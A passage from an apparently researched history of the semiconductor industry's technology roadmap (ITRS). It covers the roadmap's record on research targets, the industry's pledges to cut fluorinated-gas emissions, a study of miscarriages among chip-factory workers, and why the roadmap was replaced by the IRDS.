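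However, the committee also presented the roadmap as a prediction and allowed readers to use the targets as guidelines for forecasts wherever a manufacturing solution was known. Suppliers could hardly avoid doing so because they had to invest years ahead.

But if we accept the defence and judge the roadmap only as a guide to research, its record on EUV is fairly good. The experts were right that EUV was the most promising successor to optical lithography, and the industry did eventually need it. It also makes sense to start early on a technology that takes 20 years to develop, even if one expects it to take ten.

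The roadmap's clock speed figures were a bad guide for device researchers because they pushed them towards the wrong trade-off. The figures implied that processors would need transistors to become 17 percent faster every year. Faster transistors generally leak more, so this goal made the real problem, power, harder to solve. Kahng reports that the lower clock target of 2007 allowed the device group to reduce its own goal to 13 percent a year, which made leakage easier to control. Between 2009 and 2011, the device experts found that even 13 percent was incompatible with the limits on leakage. For 2013 and beyond, Kahng expected clock speed to grow by only 4 percent a year.

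The roadmap's text was a better guide for researchers than the clock-speed row in its table. Every edition from 2005 to 2011 listed power management among the main near-term challenges in design, so a researcher who read that list would have worked on the right problem.

The defence partly holds for larger wafers. Setting a target date may well have led engineers to examine the technical questions, as the committee intended, but the most important question was who would pay, and the working groups had no power to settle it.

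### Did the red cells steer research?

The red cells marked targets with no known manufacturable solution and were supposed to show where breakthroughs were needed. The strongest example in their favor is the insulator under a transistor's gate.

For decades this layer was silicon dioxide, and engineers made it thinner with each generation so the gate could control the current more strongly. Doering described an experimental Intel transistor whose oxide was 0.8 nanometres thick, less than three layers of atoms. At that thickness electrons tunnel through the oxide, so it no longer insulates.

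The capacitance of such a layer is proportional to κ/t, where t is its thickness and κ (kappa) measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. A material with a higher κ, known as a high-k insulator, can therefore be thicker and still give the gate the same control. A layer about 5 nanometres thick with a κ of 20 has the same capacitance as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, whose κ is 3.9, and lets far fewer electrons through.

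The roadmap identified the general problem well in advance. Nickel recounts that the 1999 edition warned that a wall of red cells at about 100 nanometres could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition said it might come as early as 2003. The 2001 edition also said that chips for portable devices might need high-k insulators by around 2005. At the time, Doering said nobody knew whether any such material would be as reliable as silicon dioxide. Intel launched chips with a high-k insulator in 2007, two years after the 2001 edition's estimate and a year before the date in the 2005 edition.

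The roadmap identified a real obstacle, and the industry removed it roughly on time. It is less clear that the roadmap's warning led to the solution. Nickel cites an account in *IEEE Spectrum* that dates the work on these materials to the mid-1990s, several years before the 1999 warning. Intel also had strong reason to solve the problem for its own products. The red cells did not start the search, though they may have brought in more university researchers and public money.

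Some testimony suggests that the roadmap influenced research funding in general. Kahng writes that its challenges and requirements "directly inform" how government agencies and industry consortia around the world allocate research funds, and that academic papers often open with "According to the ITRS". Kahng is an insider, but the influence is believable because Williams had complained in the 1990s that funding agencies followed the roadmap too closely.

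The money may not have gone to the right problems, because the people who drew up the tables had an interest in which problems were chosen. Kahng acknowledges that the design group, like every other working group, put the interests of its own industry and research community first. From 2001 its chapter included a model of what chip design would cost without better software. For a consumer chip in 2011, the model estimated a hardware design cost of $25.7 million, compared with $7.7 billion if design methods had not improved since 1993. Kahng calls the model highly influential and presents it as a way to argue for more research funding.

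The committee could not easily correct for this, since a red cell did not show which field should solve the problem. If signals travel too slowly along a chip's wires, the solution could be a better insulator between the wires or a chip design that needs fewer long wires. Kahng wanted the working groups to treat red cells as shared problems, so that money would go where it would do the most good. To find out whether it did, one would have to compare research spending on red cells with spending on equally hard problems that the roadmap left out.

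## The roadmap's own safety chapter and the pledge to cut fluorinated gases

The roadmap also had a chapter of targets for protecting workers and the environment. Meeting these targets usually costs a chipmaker money and gives it nothing extra to sell. The industry reported a large cut in its emissions of some very strong greenhouse gases, but its record on the health of women who worked in its factories is much worse.

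### What the safety group asked for

The environment, safety and health group was a late addition to the 1992 roadmap and was still fairly small in 2005. That year's edition of the ITRS lists 29 main contributors for it and about 80 for lithography.

The group's workload grew. ITRS's *Environment, Safety, and Health* (2005) explains that chipmakers had once used the same materials for four or five generations, but now needed at least one new material for nearly every generation. Chemical suppliers often had too little data on long-term toxicity. The group therefore wanted every new candidate chemical to have a standard form describing its properties and a health and safety risk assessment. It also set targets for resource use, such as cutting factories' water use from 8–10 litres per square centimetre of finished wafer to 3–5 litres by 2013.

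Some requirements applied to particular working groups. Lithography engineers had to study the ionising radiation from extreme ultraviolet machines, and packaging engineers had to eventually halve their use of water and chemicals from 1999 levels.

Many other cells in the tables contained adjectives instead of numbers. The requirement for the new high-k insulators was "ESH benign processes" (ESH stands for environment, safety and health), and for etching it was the chemistry with the "lowest ESH impact". These requirements were harder to check than a half-pitch, which can be measured with the right microscope, because an engineer could call almost any process benign.

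The group was also lenient with its colours. It used yellow for some entries for 2005, the current year, because work remained. The roadmap had a separate marking for interim solutions, but the group did not use it because the entries were closer to white than to red.

Evidence that the group ever delayed a process is hard to find, and it did not aim to. It wanted faster ways to assess chemicals "without delaying process implementation", and it expected safety improvements to also help with cost, performance and product timing. Its most practical service was probably an online table of chemicals that governments had banned or were watching, which engineers could use to avoid building a process around a material that might soon be illegal. The table could lead engineers to change a process only because governments could ban the chemicals.

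In both 2013 and 2015, ITRS's *Environment, Safety, and Health* described the execution of its programme as "largely independent" of advances in specific technologies. A programme that runs separately from the technical work probably does not change much of it.

One row did have a clear deadline. It concerned PFOS, a very persistent fluorinated chemical in the light-sensitive resists, and a related group that the table called PFAS. Chipmakers were to eliminate non-critical uses first, then research alternatives, and have PFAS-free materials for critical uses in lithography by about 2013. According to an industry article in EMSNow, the industry announced the end of its use of PFOS in 2018 and of a similar chemical, PFOA, in 2024, but both times it switched to other PFAS. An industry study, RINA's *The Impact of a Potential PFAS Restriction on the Semiconductor Sector* (2023), found no known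 alternatives for many uses of fluorocarbon materials. By today's broad definition of PFAS, then, the industry missed the target by more than a decade. (In 2005 the abbreviation often meant a narrower family of chemicals, so the authors of the table may have promised less than it now seems.)

### The 1999 agreement

Chipmakers use fluorinated gases to etch patterns and to clean the chambers where they deposit thin films. An electric discharge breaks up the gas and frees fluorine, which reacts with the unwanted material and carries it away as a new gas. Some of the original gas passes through unchanged and escapes into the air unless it is treated.

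The industry calls these gases perfluorocompounds, or PFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives their average warming effect as 10,000 times that of carbon dioxide over 100 years. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Aluminum, Semiconductor Industries Quantified for the First Time* gives atmospheric lifetimes of 50,000 years for tetrafluoromethane (CF₄) and 10,000 years for hexafluoroethane (C₂F₆).

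In 1996 EPA started a voluntary partnership with American chipmakers. EPA's *Basic Information* describes it as a catalyst for similar programmes in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. In April 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, which brings together the chip industry associations, announced a joint goal of reducing its members' PFC emissions to at least 10 percent below a baseline by the end of 2010.

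The baseline year was 1995 for the United States, Europe and Japan. Korean and Taiwanese companies had used hardly any of these gases in 1995, so a 10 percent cut from that level would have meant giving up the new production methods almost entirely. EPA's *International Activities* reports that Korea's baseline was 1997 and Taiwan's was the average of 1997 and 1999. The later baselines made the agreement easier on the two regions, but they were unlikely to join otherwise. The Council's members made more than 90 percent of the world's chips.

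The target was for total emissions, so the industry had to cut emissions per chip by more than enough to offset growth in production. If production doubles, for example, emissions per chip have to fall by 55 percent to reduce total emissions by 10 percent.

The associations relied mainly on calculations, not on measurements at the exhaust. Under the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a company's emissions of each gas are roughly

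emissions = gas used × (1 − share consumed in the process) × (1 − share treated × efficiency of treatment) × warming effect

with an addition for by-products. Suppose that a factory uses 100 kilograms of hexafluoroethane, the process consumes 40 percent of it, and equipment that destroys 90 percent of the gas treats half of the exhaust. Then 100 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 33 kilograms escape. At 11,100 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, the figure Scripps gives for this gas, that equals about 366 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company knows from its invoices how much gas it bought. The shares are harder to establish, and companies often use standard values for them.

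The roadmap's safety group copied the Council's target into its own tables. For 2011 to 2020, the target listed was only to "maintain" the 10 percent reduction, although nearly every technical row required further progress in those years.

### How 10 percent became 32

The industry did far better than it had promised. The World Semiconductor Council (2019) puts the reduction by 2010 at 32 percent. Europe cut its emissions by 41 percent, as Electronic Specifier reports, and Japan by 50.6 percent, according to its industry association JEITA. (Had the associations then followed the roadmap's "maintain" row, they could have let emissions rise again by almost a third.)

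Semiconductor Digest attributes the reduction to chipmakers replacing the older cleaning gases with nitrogen trifluoride and, in many cases, installing equipment that treats the exhaust. The magazine wrongly says that nitrogen trifluoride is not a greenhouse gas. It is a very strong one, and *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases* notes that governments later added it to the gases covered by the Kyoto Protocol. The switch helped because the new gas breaks up almost completely during cleaning, so much less of it escapes.

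Suppliers could therefore sell chipmakers a substitute that did the same job. This also helped production. EPA's *Semiconductor Industry* describes the partnership as a search for technologies that would reduce emissions and "improve production efficiencies", so the companies may have wanted some of the changes anyway. The target gave suppliers a reason to develop them. In a paper written before the deadline, EPA noted that the roadmap included the goal and expected the agreement to shape the market for reduction technology. SEMATECH's manufacturing subsidiary, the International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative, also surveyed chipmakers and suppliers about their methods and shared the results in *Reduction of Perfluorocompound (PFC) Emissions* (2005).

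It also helped that few companies had to agree. SIA signed a later agreement with EPA on behalf of just 21 manufacturers. Because nearly all major producers had the same goal, a company that paid for treatment equipment had less reason to fear that its rivals would avoid the expense. RINA concludes that the pledges on PFCs and PFOS worked only because the whole industry cooperated.

The companies had regulation in mind as well. In a talk on the partnership, Chuck Fraust, an industry safety director, listed the "traditional command and control approach" and the industry's experience of eliminating ozone-depleting CFCs as part of its background (Fraust (2002), in *Benefits of Established Industrial Partnerships*). Later, a Semiconductor Industry Association paper for California's air regulator included a section on the industry's long commitment to reducing PFCs. European chipmakers publicised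 their cuts in 2021, while the EU was reviewing its rules on fluorinated gases. A record of voluntary cuts helps companies that want a say in such rules, so they have a reason to meet their targets even when customers do not care.

### Weaker goals after 2010

In 2011 the Council, which now included China, set a new goal of cutting emissions per square centimetre of silicon by 30 percent from the 2010 level by 2020. Its earlier promise had been to reduce total emissions. The plan was to use the best available practices in new factories, but it did not require them in older ones, where new equipment is often harder to install.

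| Agreed in | What the industry promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Total emissions at least 10% below baseline by 2010 | 32% below |
| 2011 | Emissions per cm² of silicon 30% below 2010 by 2020 | 22.9% below |
| 2022 | A "reduction rate" of 85% by 2030, from 82.6% in 2022 | Not yet due |

Total emissions started rising again. In 2017 they were 3.9 percent above the 2010 level, according to the World Semiconductor Council's *22nd WSC Joint Statement* (2018). A year later they were 18 percent above it, even though emissions per square centimetre had fallen 18 percent since 2010, because the industry was processing about 44 percent more silicon than in 2010 (1.18 / 0.82 ≈ 1.44). The Council blamed the rise on more complex manufacturing, new gases and changes in how companies measured emissions.

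ESIA, the European association, reported the 2020 result of 22.9 percent as an achievement in *Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic* (2021) and did not mention the 30 percent goal. If factories processed at least as much silicon in 2020 as in 2018, total emissions were still at least 11 percent above the 2010 level. European chipmakers cut their emissions by 42 percent over the decade, so emissions elsewhere must have grown considerably.

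The 2030 goal is harder to judge because the World Semiconductor Council (2026) does not explain what the "reduction rate" is a percentage of. It probably means the share of potential emissions that companies prevent. If so, the share that escapes would fall from 17.4 to 15 percent, a cut of about 14 percent in eight years. A 16 percent rise in potential emissions would cancel out that cut.

The promise to report has also become vaguer. Under the 2011 agreement, the Council was to publish its progress every year. The World Semiconductor Council (2025) said it "will periodically publish" results, and a year later it only "aims to share" them.

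Most likely, the first 10 percent cut in emissions, and much of the full 32 percent, came from changes that were cheap or even profitable, while further cuts meant buying treatment equipment that did not improve the chips. This is a guess, because the available figures do not include what companies spent, but it would explain why the industry cut emissions by about three times its first target and then missed an easier kind of target.

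### Checking the totals against the air

The Council published combined figures for the associations, so outsiders could not tell which companies had cut their emissions. If ten equally large companies promise a joint reduction of 10 percent, they can meet the target even if nine cut 12 percent each and the tenth does nothing.

These gases remain in the atmosphere practically forever, so scientists can check emissions independently by calculating the world's total from how fast the concentrations rise. The main difficulty is that aluminium smelters emit the same two gases. Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying Aluminum and Semiconductor Industry Perfluorocarbon Emissions from Atmospheric Measurements*, separated the two industries' emissions using the ratio in which each industry emits the gases.

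Suppose, using invented numbers, that smelters emit 1 tonne of hexafluoroethane for every 10 tonnes of tetrafluoromethane, and chip factories emit 1 tonne for every 2. One year the world emits 100 tonnes of tetrafluoromethane and 14 of hexafluoroethane. If smelters had emitted all of the tetrafluoromethane, there would be only 10 tonnes of hexafluoroethane. The only split that gives 14 is 90 tonnes of tetrafluoromethane from smelters and 10 from chip factories.

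Kim and colleagues found more of the gases in the air than the reported emissions could explain. They attribute the difference to underestimated emissions from the world's chip industry between 1990 and 2010, and from China's aluminium industry after 2002. The 1990 to 2010 period includes the baseline years and the deadline of the Council's first agreement.

The 32 percent could still be right. If the associations missed the same share of emissions in 1995 and 2010, both totals would be too low but the percentage would be correct. The estimate also covers chipmakers outside the Council. But nobody can confirm the size of the cut from the associations' figures alone, and the outside evidence gives reason to doubt those figures.

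A more recent atmospheric study, *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, found that China's emissions of both gases rose rapidly over about a decade. Its C2F6 emissions rose by more than the global total did, so emissions elsewhere fell. Chip and display factories are probably considerable sources in the country's richer regions.

The voluntary partnership in the United States ended in 2010, and EPA has since collected emissions data from individual factories through its greenhouse gas reporting programme. The *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, from the think tank interface, adds up the emissions reported by 28 chipmakers worldwide. Their direct emissions of all greenhouse gases rose from 15.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2015 to 27.2 million in 2021, then fell to 18.9 million in 2023.

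### Miscarriages among factory workers

Before the industry set any target for gases, it faced a more urgent safety problem, a possible link between chip production and miscarriage. In the 1980s a study at a Digital Equipment Corporation chip factory found that women in production had about twice the usual rate of miscarriage. The study included only 34 pregnancies in the production area, so the result could have been chance. SIA paid for a much larger study. According to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*, it cost $3.8 million, and the university's researchers designed and conducted it independently.

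The researchers announced their results in 1992, and *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) describes the whole project. In one part, the team screened 6,088 current and former employees of 14 companies, interviewed 904 women who had been pregnant between 1986 and 1989, and confirmed reported miscarriages from medical records. In another part, they tested the urine of about 400 women daily, which revealed even pregnancies that ended before the woman knew of them. These results did not depend on memory, but only 53 women conceived.

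In the interview study, women in the fabrication rooms, where workers process the wafers, had 1.43 times the miscarriage risk of other employees, after adjustment for age, smoking and other factors. In the urine study, the figure was 1.25. Neither result is conclusive alone, because both 95 percent confidence intervals (0.95 to 2.09 and 0.63 to 1.76) include 1, which would mean no difference.

The evidence on particular chemicals is stronger. Resists and the liquids used to develop them contained ethylene-based glycol ethers, solvents already known to harm reproduction. Women with higher exposure to resist chemicals had 2.18 times the risk of miscarriage (confidence interval 1.30 to 3.40). In the most exposed group, 10 of 33 pregnancies ended in miscarriage. Fabrication workers who handled neither these chemicals nor a fluoride etching mixture had about the same risk as women outside the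 fabrication rooms (0.98 times).

Workers were exposed to the solvents along with other chemicals, so the team could not fully separate their effects. Women who reported extreme stress at work also had about twice the risk of miscarriage, but adjusting for stress barely changed the result for resist chemicals. A separate study at IBM found similar results, with 1.4 times the risk for clean-room workers in general and 2.3 times for those with high potential exposure to the solvents. Schenker and colleagues concluded that glycol ethers probably caused miscarriages.

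The concentrations in the air had been well below the occupational limits, so a factory could follow the rules and still expose its workers to a serious risk. A company that judged its safety by those limits would have seen no reason to act.

American chipmakers promised to phase out these solvents. But *Prolonged Time to Pregnancy in Female Workers Exposed to Ethylene Glycol Ethers* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 1997) found that women with potential exposure at a wafer factory in Taiwan took longer to become pregnant. The team asked about past pregnancies, so some of this exposure may date from before the American results. *Semiconductor Industry Health Study in Taiwan* (Chen, 2012) also reports a survey of 606 women workers that linked probable exposure to long menstrual cycles. The American promise did not by itself protect workers at a Taiwanese factory, and by the late 1990s a growing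 share of the world's chips came from Asia.

Taiwan and Korea had co-written the roadmap since 1999, so it could have addressed this. But its 2005 tables of chemical requirements have no row for glycol ethers. The rows on worker protection require new machines to meet international safety guidelines but set no exposure limit or target for illness.

The Council collects some safety data. From 2013 to 2018, four of its six associations reported about 0.5 work-related injuries a year per 100 full-time employees. By 2026, five of the six contributed data. These figures are useful for tracking accidents, but they are unlikely to capture a miscarriage or a disease that appears years later.

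### Who pays and who can check

Chipmakers bought both the gases and the solvents for production, and customers would not notice if they switched to something safer. (AI developers face a similar problem with safety work that does not improve their products.) But promises about the gases were easier to check than promises about the solvents. A chipmaker can calculate its gas emissions from purchase records, and scientists can check the world total with atmospheric measurements. Detecting the solvents' effect took a multimillion-dollar study of thousands of women, which required the companies' cooperation.

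Governments also paid more attention to the gases than to the solvents. The EPA had helped to start the programme, and stricter rules on the gases were a real possibility in several regions. Companies already complied with the legal limits on solvents, and a government in one country could do little about factories in another.

The 1999 agreement is therefore good evidence that rivals can meet a voluntary safety target when the target is a shared number, suppliers can sell them a substitute and regulators are watching. It is weaker evidence that they will keep making progress once the cheap measures run out. After 2010 the associations still had the same measurements and forum, but they chose a goal that let total emissions grow, and missed it without any stated penalty.

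## Why the roadmap ended and what replaced it

The safety group wrote its last chapter for the 2015 edition, the roadmap's final one. The associations closed the ITRS in mid-2016, while chips were still improving. The people who ran the roadmap and the scholars who have studied it explain the closure differently, but their explanations overlap more than they first appear to.

### Three end dates

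The roadmap ended in stages, so accounts date its end to 2015, 2016 or 2017. The last full edition in the old form was the 2013 edition, which the Semiconductor Industry Association released on 1 April 2014 with a notice, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Explores Next 15 Years of Chip Technology* (2014). By then the committee had decided to reorganise. IEEE's *What is the IRDS*, the successor's history, dates that decision to a meeting in Taiwan in December 2012. Gargini, the committee's chairman, told Semiconductor Digest that the need for change had been clear since 2010, when tablet computers were catching on. He outlined the change to the working groups by 2012, treated 2013 as a hybrid year and had the groups work only on the new version in 2014. The revision expected at the end of that year did not appear.

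The sponsors left one after another. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, reports that SEMATECH and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) supported the 2013 edition but not the next one. SEMATECH stopped operating as a separate organisation in 2015, after its largest members had withdrawn. SIA then told the roadmap's participants that it would not pay for further work (Singer, 2016, *New roadmap, new strategy*).

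On 4 May 2016 the engineering society IEEE announced the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), with Gargini in charge. SIA and its partners did not release the last ITRS edition, dated 2015, until 8 July, according to Lobner's *2015 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) and Moore's Law*. IEEE published white papers for 2016 but counts the 2017 edition as the first of the new series. Writers who say the roadmap ended in 2015 are therefore usually going by the date on the last edition's cover. Sponsorship and publishing stopped in 2016, and a complete replacement existed from 2017.

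### Starting from the phone

The old roadmap started with a half-pitch for each year, and companies that built phones and computers used the chips that resulted. The reorganised roadmap, called ITRS 2.0, started with products such as smartphones and small servers and then specified the chips they would need.

Suppose a phone's battery holds 15 watt-hours and has to last ten hours, so the phone can draw 1.5 watts on average. If the screen and radios take 1 watt, the processor gets half a watt. That limits how fast its transistors can run and how much current they can leak, and a finer half-pitch is worth paying for only if it helps the processor do more within that half watt. The 2013 ITRS overview noted that chip designers used to pursue performance alone and now mainly tried to reduce power.

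Seven focus teams replaced the 17 working groups. A team called More Moore dealt with further shrinking, and Factory Integration dealt with making chips cheaply in high volume. Together, these two covered most of the old roadmap's subject matter. Beyond CMOS looked at possible replacements for CMOS, the standard transistor technology. The other four teams studied whole systems, the wired and wireless links between systems, components that do not improve by shrinking (such as sensors), and ways to combine separately made parts.

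### Shrinking became expensive before it became impossible

Newspapers connected the reorganisation with the end of Moore's law. Drawing on a report in *Nature*, the Christian Science Monitor wrote in *Moore's law is coming to an end. Blame quantum uncertainty* that companies could no longer follow the law and that the needs of devices would guide the next roadmap.

The physical limits were real but too distant to explain why the roadmap ended in 2016. In 2013 the committee expected two-dimensional shrinking to reach fundamental limits near the end of its forecasts, which ran to 2028, and chipmakers to stack transistors in layers after that. In about 2017, Thomas Conte, co-chair of the IEEE initiative that sponsored the IRDS, told the optical communications news site Gazettabyte that CMOS had new generations left for another 10 to 15 years. He said Dennard scaling, in which heat per unit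 of area stays constant as transistors shrink, had ended.

The lack of an agreed successor to CMOS was a more immediate problem for a planning body. Khan counts over 20 candidates in the roadmap's chapter on future devices between 2001 and 2013. The group added and dropped candidates as research progressed. It listed single-electron transistors in every edition from 2001 to 2009, then removed them. Hundreds of suppliers can prepare for a smaller version of a transistor they already know, but they cannot all prepare for 20 different devices, most of which have no working prototype.

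Cost was also a problem. From 2013, companies reported at industry conferences that transistors were becoming more expensive in generations finer than 28 nanometres, though Intel said its own costs per transistor were still falling. Khan blames the increase partly on the delay to extreme ultraviolet lithography. Many chipmakers have no reason to adopt a new generation that doesn't make transistors cheaper, whatever date the roadmap gives.

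Many chip companies kept using older manufacturing processes. In the third quarter of 2016, TSMC still earned about a tenth of its sales from its 0.15 and 0.18 micrometre processes, which it had introduced around 2000. Bill Martin, an engineer who had used the roadmap at the chip company VLSI Technology, wrote in 3D InCites in 2015 that the economics were becoming "prohibitive for all but a few companies".

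### From 29 companies to three

Khan cites counts by the market research firm VLSI Research showing that 29 companies had factories at the leading edge in 2001, when the industry was introducing the 130-nanometre node, and 8 did by 2015, in the generation that chipmakers labelled "16/14". GlobalFoundries was then making such chips. Its technology chief, Gary Patton, told a 2016 conference that the company would "innovate to add value other than simple scaling", Semiconductor Digest reported. Two years later GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometre process, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies outside China developing the most advanced logic chips.

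Few new chip companies were forming. Venture capitalists gave first funding to 44 chip start-ups in 2003, but to only 36 in the five years from 2007 to 2011. The equipment makers merged too.

A shared table is most useful when there are many companies on both sides of the market. If 29 chipmakers each have to explain their plans to 40 suppliers (an invented number), that takes 1,160 conversations, and a public document can replace the first round. Three chipmakers need only 120 conversations, which they can hold under confidentiality agreements, and they can tell each supplier more than they would publish.

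Publishing the roadmap also revealed more about each company's plans as the number of companies fell. A date set by the second company to reach production reveals little when there are ten memory makers, but when there are only two, it is always the slower company's date, so the faster one learns its rival's exact plan. By 2013 the industry was close to that point, with three companies making nearly all of the world's DRAM. None of the people who ran the roadmap gave this as a reason for ending it, but it would have made honest answers to the questionnaire harder to get.

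The largest companies had already found other ways to steer their suppliers. In the early 2000s, several consortia worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung instead bought a combined 23 percent of ASML and promised it 1.38 billion euros for research over five years. Customers that own part of a supplier and fund its research don't need a published table to tell it what they want. The research funding came to 276 million euros a year, hundreds of times what the roadmap had cost in the mid-1990s, though it paid for developing machines rather than producing a document.

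Khan describes a similar change at the research organisations. SRC and the Belgian centre imec began to let members choose which projects their money funded, so part of the joint work became private contract research. SRC had been losing full members since the early 1990s.

IBM's earlier work on copper wiring for chips shows what the leaders gained by this. IBM spent decades on basic research into copper. Within a few years of its success, competitors that had done no such research were also using copper, helped by the industry's shared research bodies. The industry and its customers benefited, but IBM got only a short head start for its investment.

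### Control passes to the phone makers

The committee's own explanation, in the introduction to its 2013 overview, was that power had shifted between chipmakers and their customers. In the 1980s, computer makers and other system companies decided what a chip had to do. In the 1990s, processors improved so much each time transistors shrank that chipmakers gained control over performance and profits, and the industry's revenue grew by 17 percent a year. Then contract manufacturers made advanced processes available to companies without factories, and whole systems could fit on cheap chips. By 2013, the committee wrote, system companies were "once again in the position to fully control system design".

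Khan's evidence supports this account. Phone makers kept most of the profit from smartphones and paid much less for chips than computer makers did. Apple began designing its own chips in 2008, and Amazon and Google later did the same. Google reported that a chip it had designed for machine learning achieved a hundredfold improvement over standard chips on certain measures, despite using an older manufacturing process. A customer that can gain this much through design has less reason to care when the next half-pitch arrives.

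These customers mostly stayed out of the industry's joint organisations. IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation, Honeywell and Hewlett-Packard, the large computer makers of the 1980s, had been early members of SRC. The technology companies that started designing chips in the 2000s and 2010s did not join and showed little interest in doing so. As a result, the companies that knew most about future products had no stake in ITRS 2.0, which was meant to plan from product needs.

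### What the sponsors said

SIA gave a short explanation for closing the ITRS. In its announcement, which appeared in Semiconductor Digest's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors examines next 15 years of chip innovation*, SIA cited "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges" and said industry leaders had decided to move on to new ways of advancing research. It also pointed to *Rebooting the IT Revolution*, a report on research gaps it had written with SRC. HPCwire added that SIA would continue its own research. None of this explains why the new research needs ruled out a roadmap.

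Conte told Gazettabyte that everyone except the sponsors received ITRS 2.0 well. This was no surprise, Conte said, because the sponsors started their thinking at the transistor and worked up. SIA's members sold chips, so a roadmap that began with phones and data centres would have meant paying to study their customers' questions.

This explanation is plausible for SIA but incomplete. SRC and SEMATECH stopped their support after the 2013 edition, before the new teams had published a full roadmap. They may have left in anticipation of the change, which Gargini had announced in 2012, but SEMATECH was also losing the members that funded it. SRC later led its own roadmap covering packaging and whole systems as well as transistors, so a broad scope alone cannot explain why it left.

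IEEE gives a gentler account, in which the roadmap's subject grew too broad for the organisations hosting it. IEEE says that once ITRS 2.0 included wireless links, optical fibre and devices that did not use electrons, it needed a scientific organisation that already covered all of these. Gargini and IEEE had a new roadmap to launch, so they had good reason to describe the change as growth.

### How the explanations fit together

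Most of these explanations are causally connected. Physical difficulties made each generation more expensive, which drove most companies away from the leading edge. The few that remained could deal with suppliers directly. Meanwhile, slower gains from shrinking transistors led customers to look for improvements in chip design, so the industry's needs diverged and the committee reorganised the roadmap. Khan combines the explanations in much this way and gives more weight to the falling number of firms than Gargini, Conte or SIA did in public.

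The fall in the number of companies does seem to have mattered more than the shift from desktop computers to phones. If 29 companies had still been competing to reach the next node in 2015, they and their suppliers would have needed common dates, whatever the main product was. With only three, the case for a public table would have been weak even if everyone had still been buying desktop computers. Money is an unlikely reason for the roadmap's end, since it cost so little.

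The number of firms does not explain the timing, though, because it had been falling since at least 2001 and the roadmap was still adding experts in 2005. The reorganisation probably determined when SIA left, since it meant asking the remaining sponsors to pay for something new just as they needed the old version less.

### The IRDS

The IRDS kept the ITRS's 15-year horizon and much of its method. At a two-day meeting at imec in 2016, participants reviewed the work of both the new focus teams and the old working groups. Measurement and yield each had a chapter in the ITRS and have been IRDS topics since 2016.

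The top level of the process is new. In Conte's description, one team picks important applications, measures how their performance is changing and looks for obstacles. One of the first applications was feature recognition, a machine learning task. A second team considered four kinds of system: data centres, phones and tablets, small connected devices, and the control systems of machines such as robots and cars. The device teams are supposed to use these findings to set their targets. The editors planned to combine the two teams' work in a white paper for 2024.

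People from industry, government laboratories and universities take part. Conte said companies mostly want their immediate problems solved, academics prefer questions with a 15-year horizon, and government laboratories and imec fall in between. The contributors came from the same five regions as before. China had not joined by 2017. Conte regretted this and attributed it to a lack of contacts.

IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) 2020 Edition* (2020) calls the series the "continuation and extension" of the earlier roadmaps. The series is free to use. According to IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap*, the latest full edition is from 2024 and was updated in 2025.

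The associations behind the ITRS represented the companies that bought chipmaking equipment, so toolmakers could treat the roadmap's dates as a rough indication of future demand. But the IRDS is run by IEEE, a society of engineers that doesn't buy this equipment. When the IRDS objected to the industry's node names in 2020, chipmakers kept using them.

### A national roadmap and private ones

In October 2023 SRC published the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies Roadmap, with support from NIST. Some 300 people from more than 100 organisations worked on it. The roadmap covers packaging, design, materials, security and worker training. Packaging had become much more important because companies increasingly built a large processor from several smaller chips in one package.

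The 2023 roadmap is an American plan, written while the US government was spending heavily to bring chip production back to the country. The government's priorities had changed more than the supply chain had. The earlier roadmap went international in 1998 because no single country led in everything, and that was still true in 2023, when the most advanced exposure tools came from the Netherlands and most of the most advanced chips from Taiwan.

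Chipmakers also present their own roadmaps. *TSMC has postponed the introduction of High-NA EUV technology*, a short trade article, reports that TSMC presented its manufacturing plans up to 2029 at a 2026 customer conference. Such a roadmap covers about three years and gives the dates when customers can order a process. A company has little reason to publish anything like the red cells, which would show customers which parts of its plan may fail, so outsiders have lost that information about the leading firms.

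### What was lost

The leading chipmakers mostly did not slow down or fall out of step with their suppliers after the ITRS ended, which suggests that its end did not leave a serious gap. TSMC began producing its 3-nanometre generation in 2022 and its 2-nanometre generation in 2025. Samsung switched in 2022 to a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides, and Intel and TSMC followed. A change like that requires new materials, etching tools and measuring instruments at the same time, which is the kind of problem the roadmap was set up to solve. Intel's long delay after its 14-nanometre process is weak evidence of a gap, because it began while the ITRS still existed and TSMC, which bought from many of the same suppliers, had no comparable delay.

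This test has two weaknesses. The leading companies needed a public roadmap least, and they spent those years using ideas from the ITRS period. The last ITRS edition listed the surrounding gate among the main advances expected by about 2020, and the roadmap's tables had included extreme ultraviolet light since the start of the century. New technology can take 20 years to reach a factory, so any damage to early research might not show until the 2030s.

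Khan worries mostly about chip users that don't design their own chips. Companies that build products on chips need to know roughly what chips will be able to do in five or ten years. For decades, carmakers, hospitals and software firms could use Moore's law to predict this at no cost. Once a few large companies design chips for their own purposes, the gains go to those that can afford a design team, and other users find it harder to plan. Khan also thinks too little money went into finding a successor to CMOS. The main American programme had about $20 million a year, a tenth of SEMATECH's original budget.

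The closure cannot have caused the low funding, because that programme started in 2005, when the ITRS was at its largest. The closure may even have helped long-term research in one respect. Khan notes that the roadmap had pulled university work towards the industry's most pressing short-term problems, and SRC had reorganised its research to match the chapters of the 1994 edition. Nobody seems to have measured how smaller suppliers and universities fared without the ITRS, and they can still read the IRDS for free.

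### A larger mask by 2033

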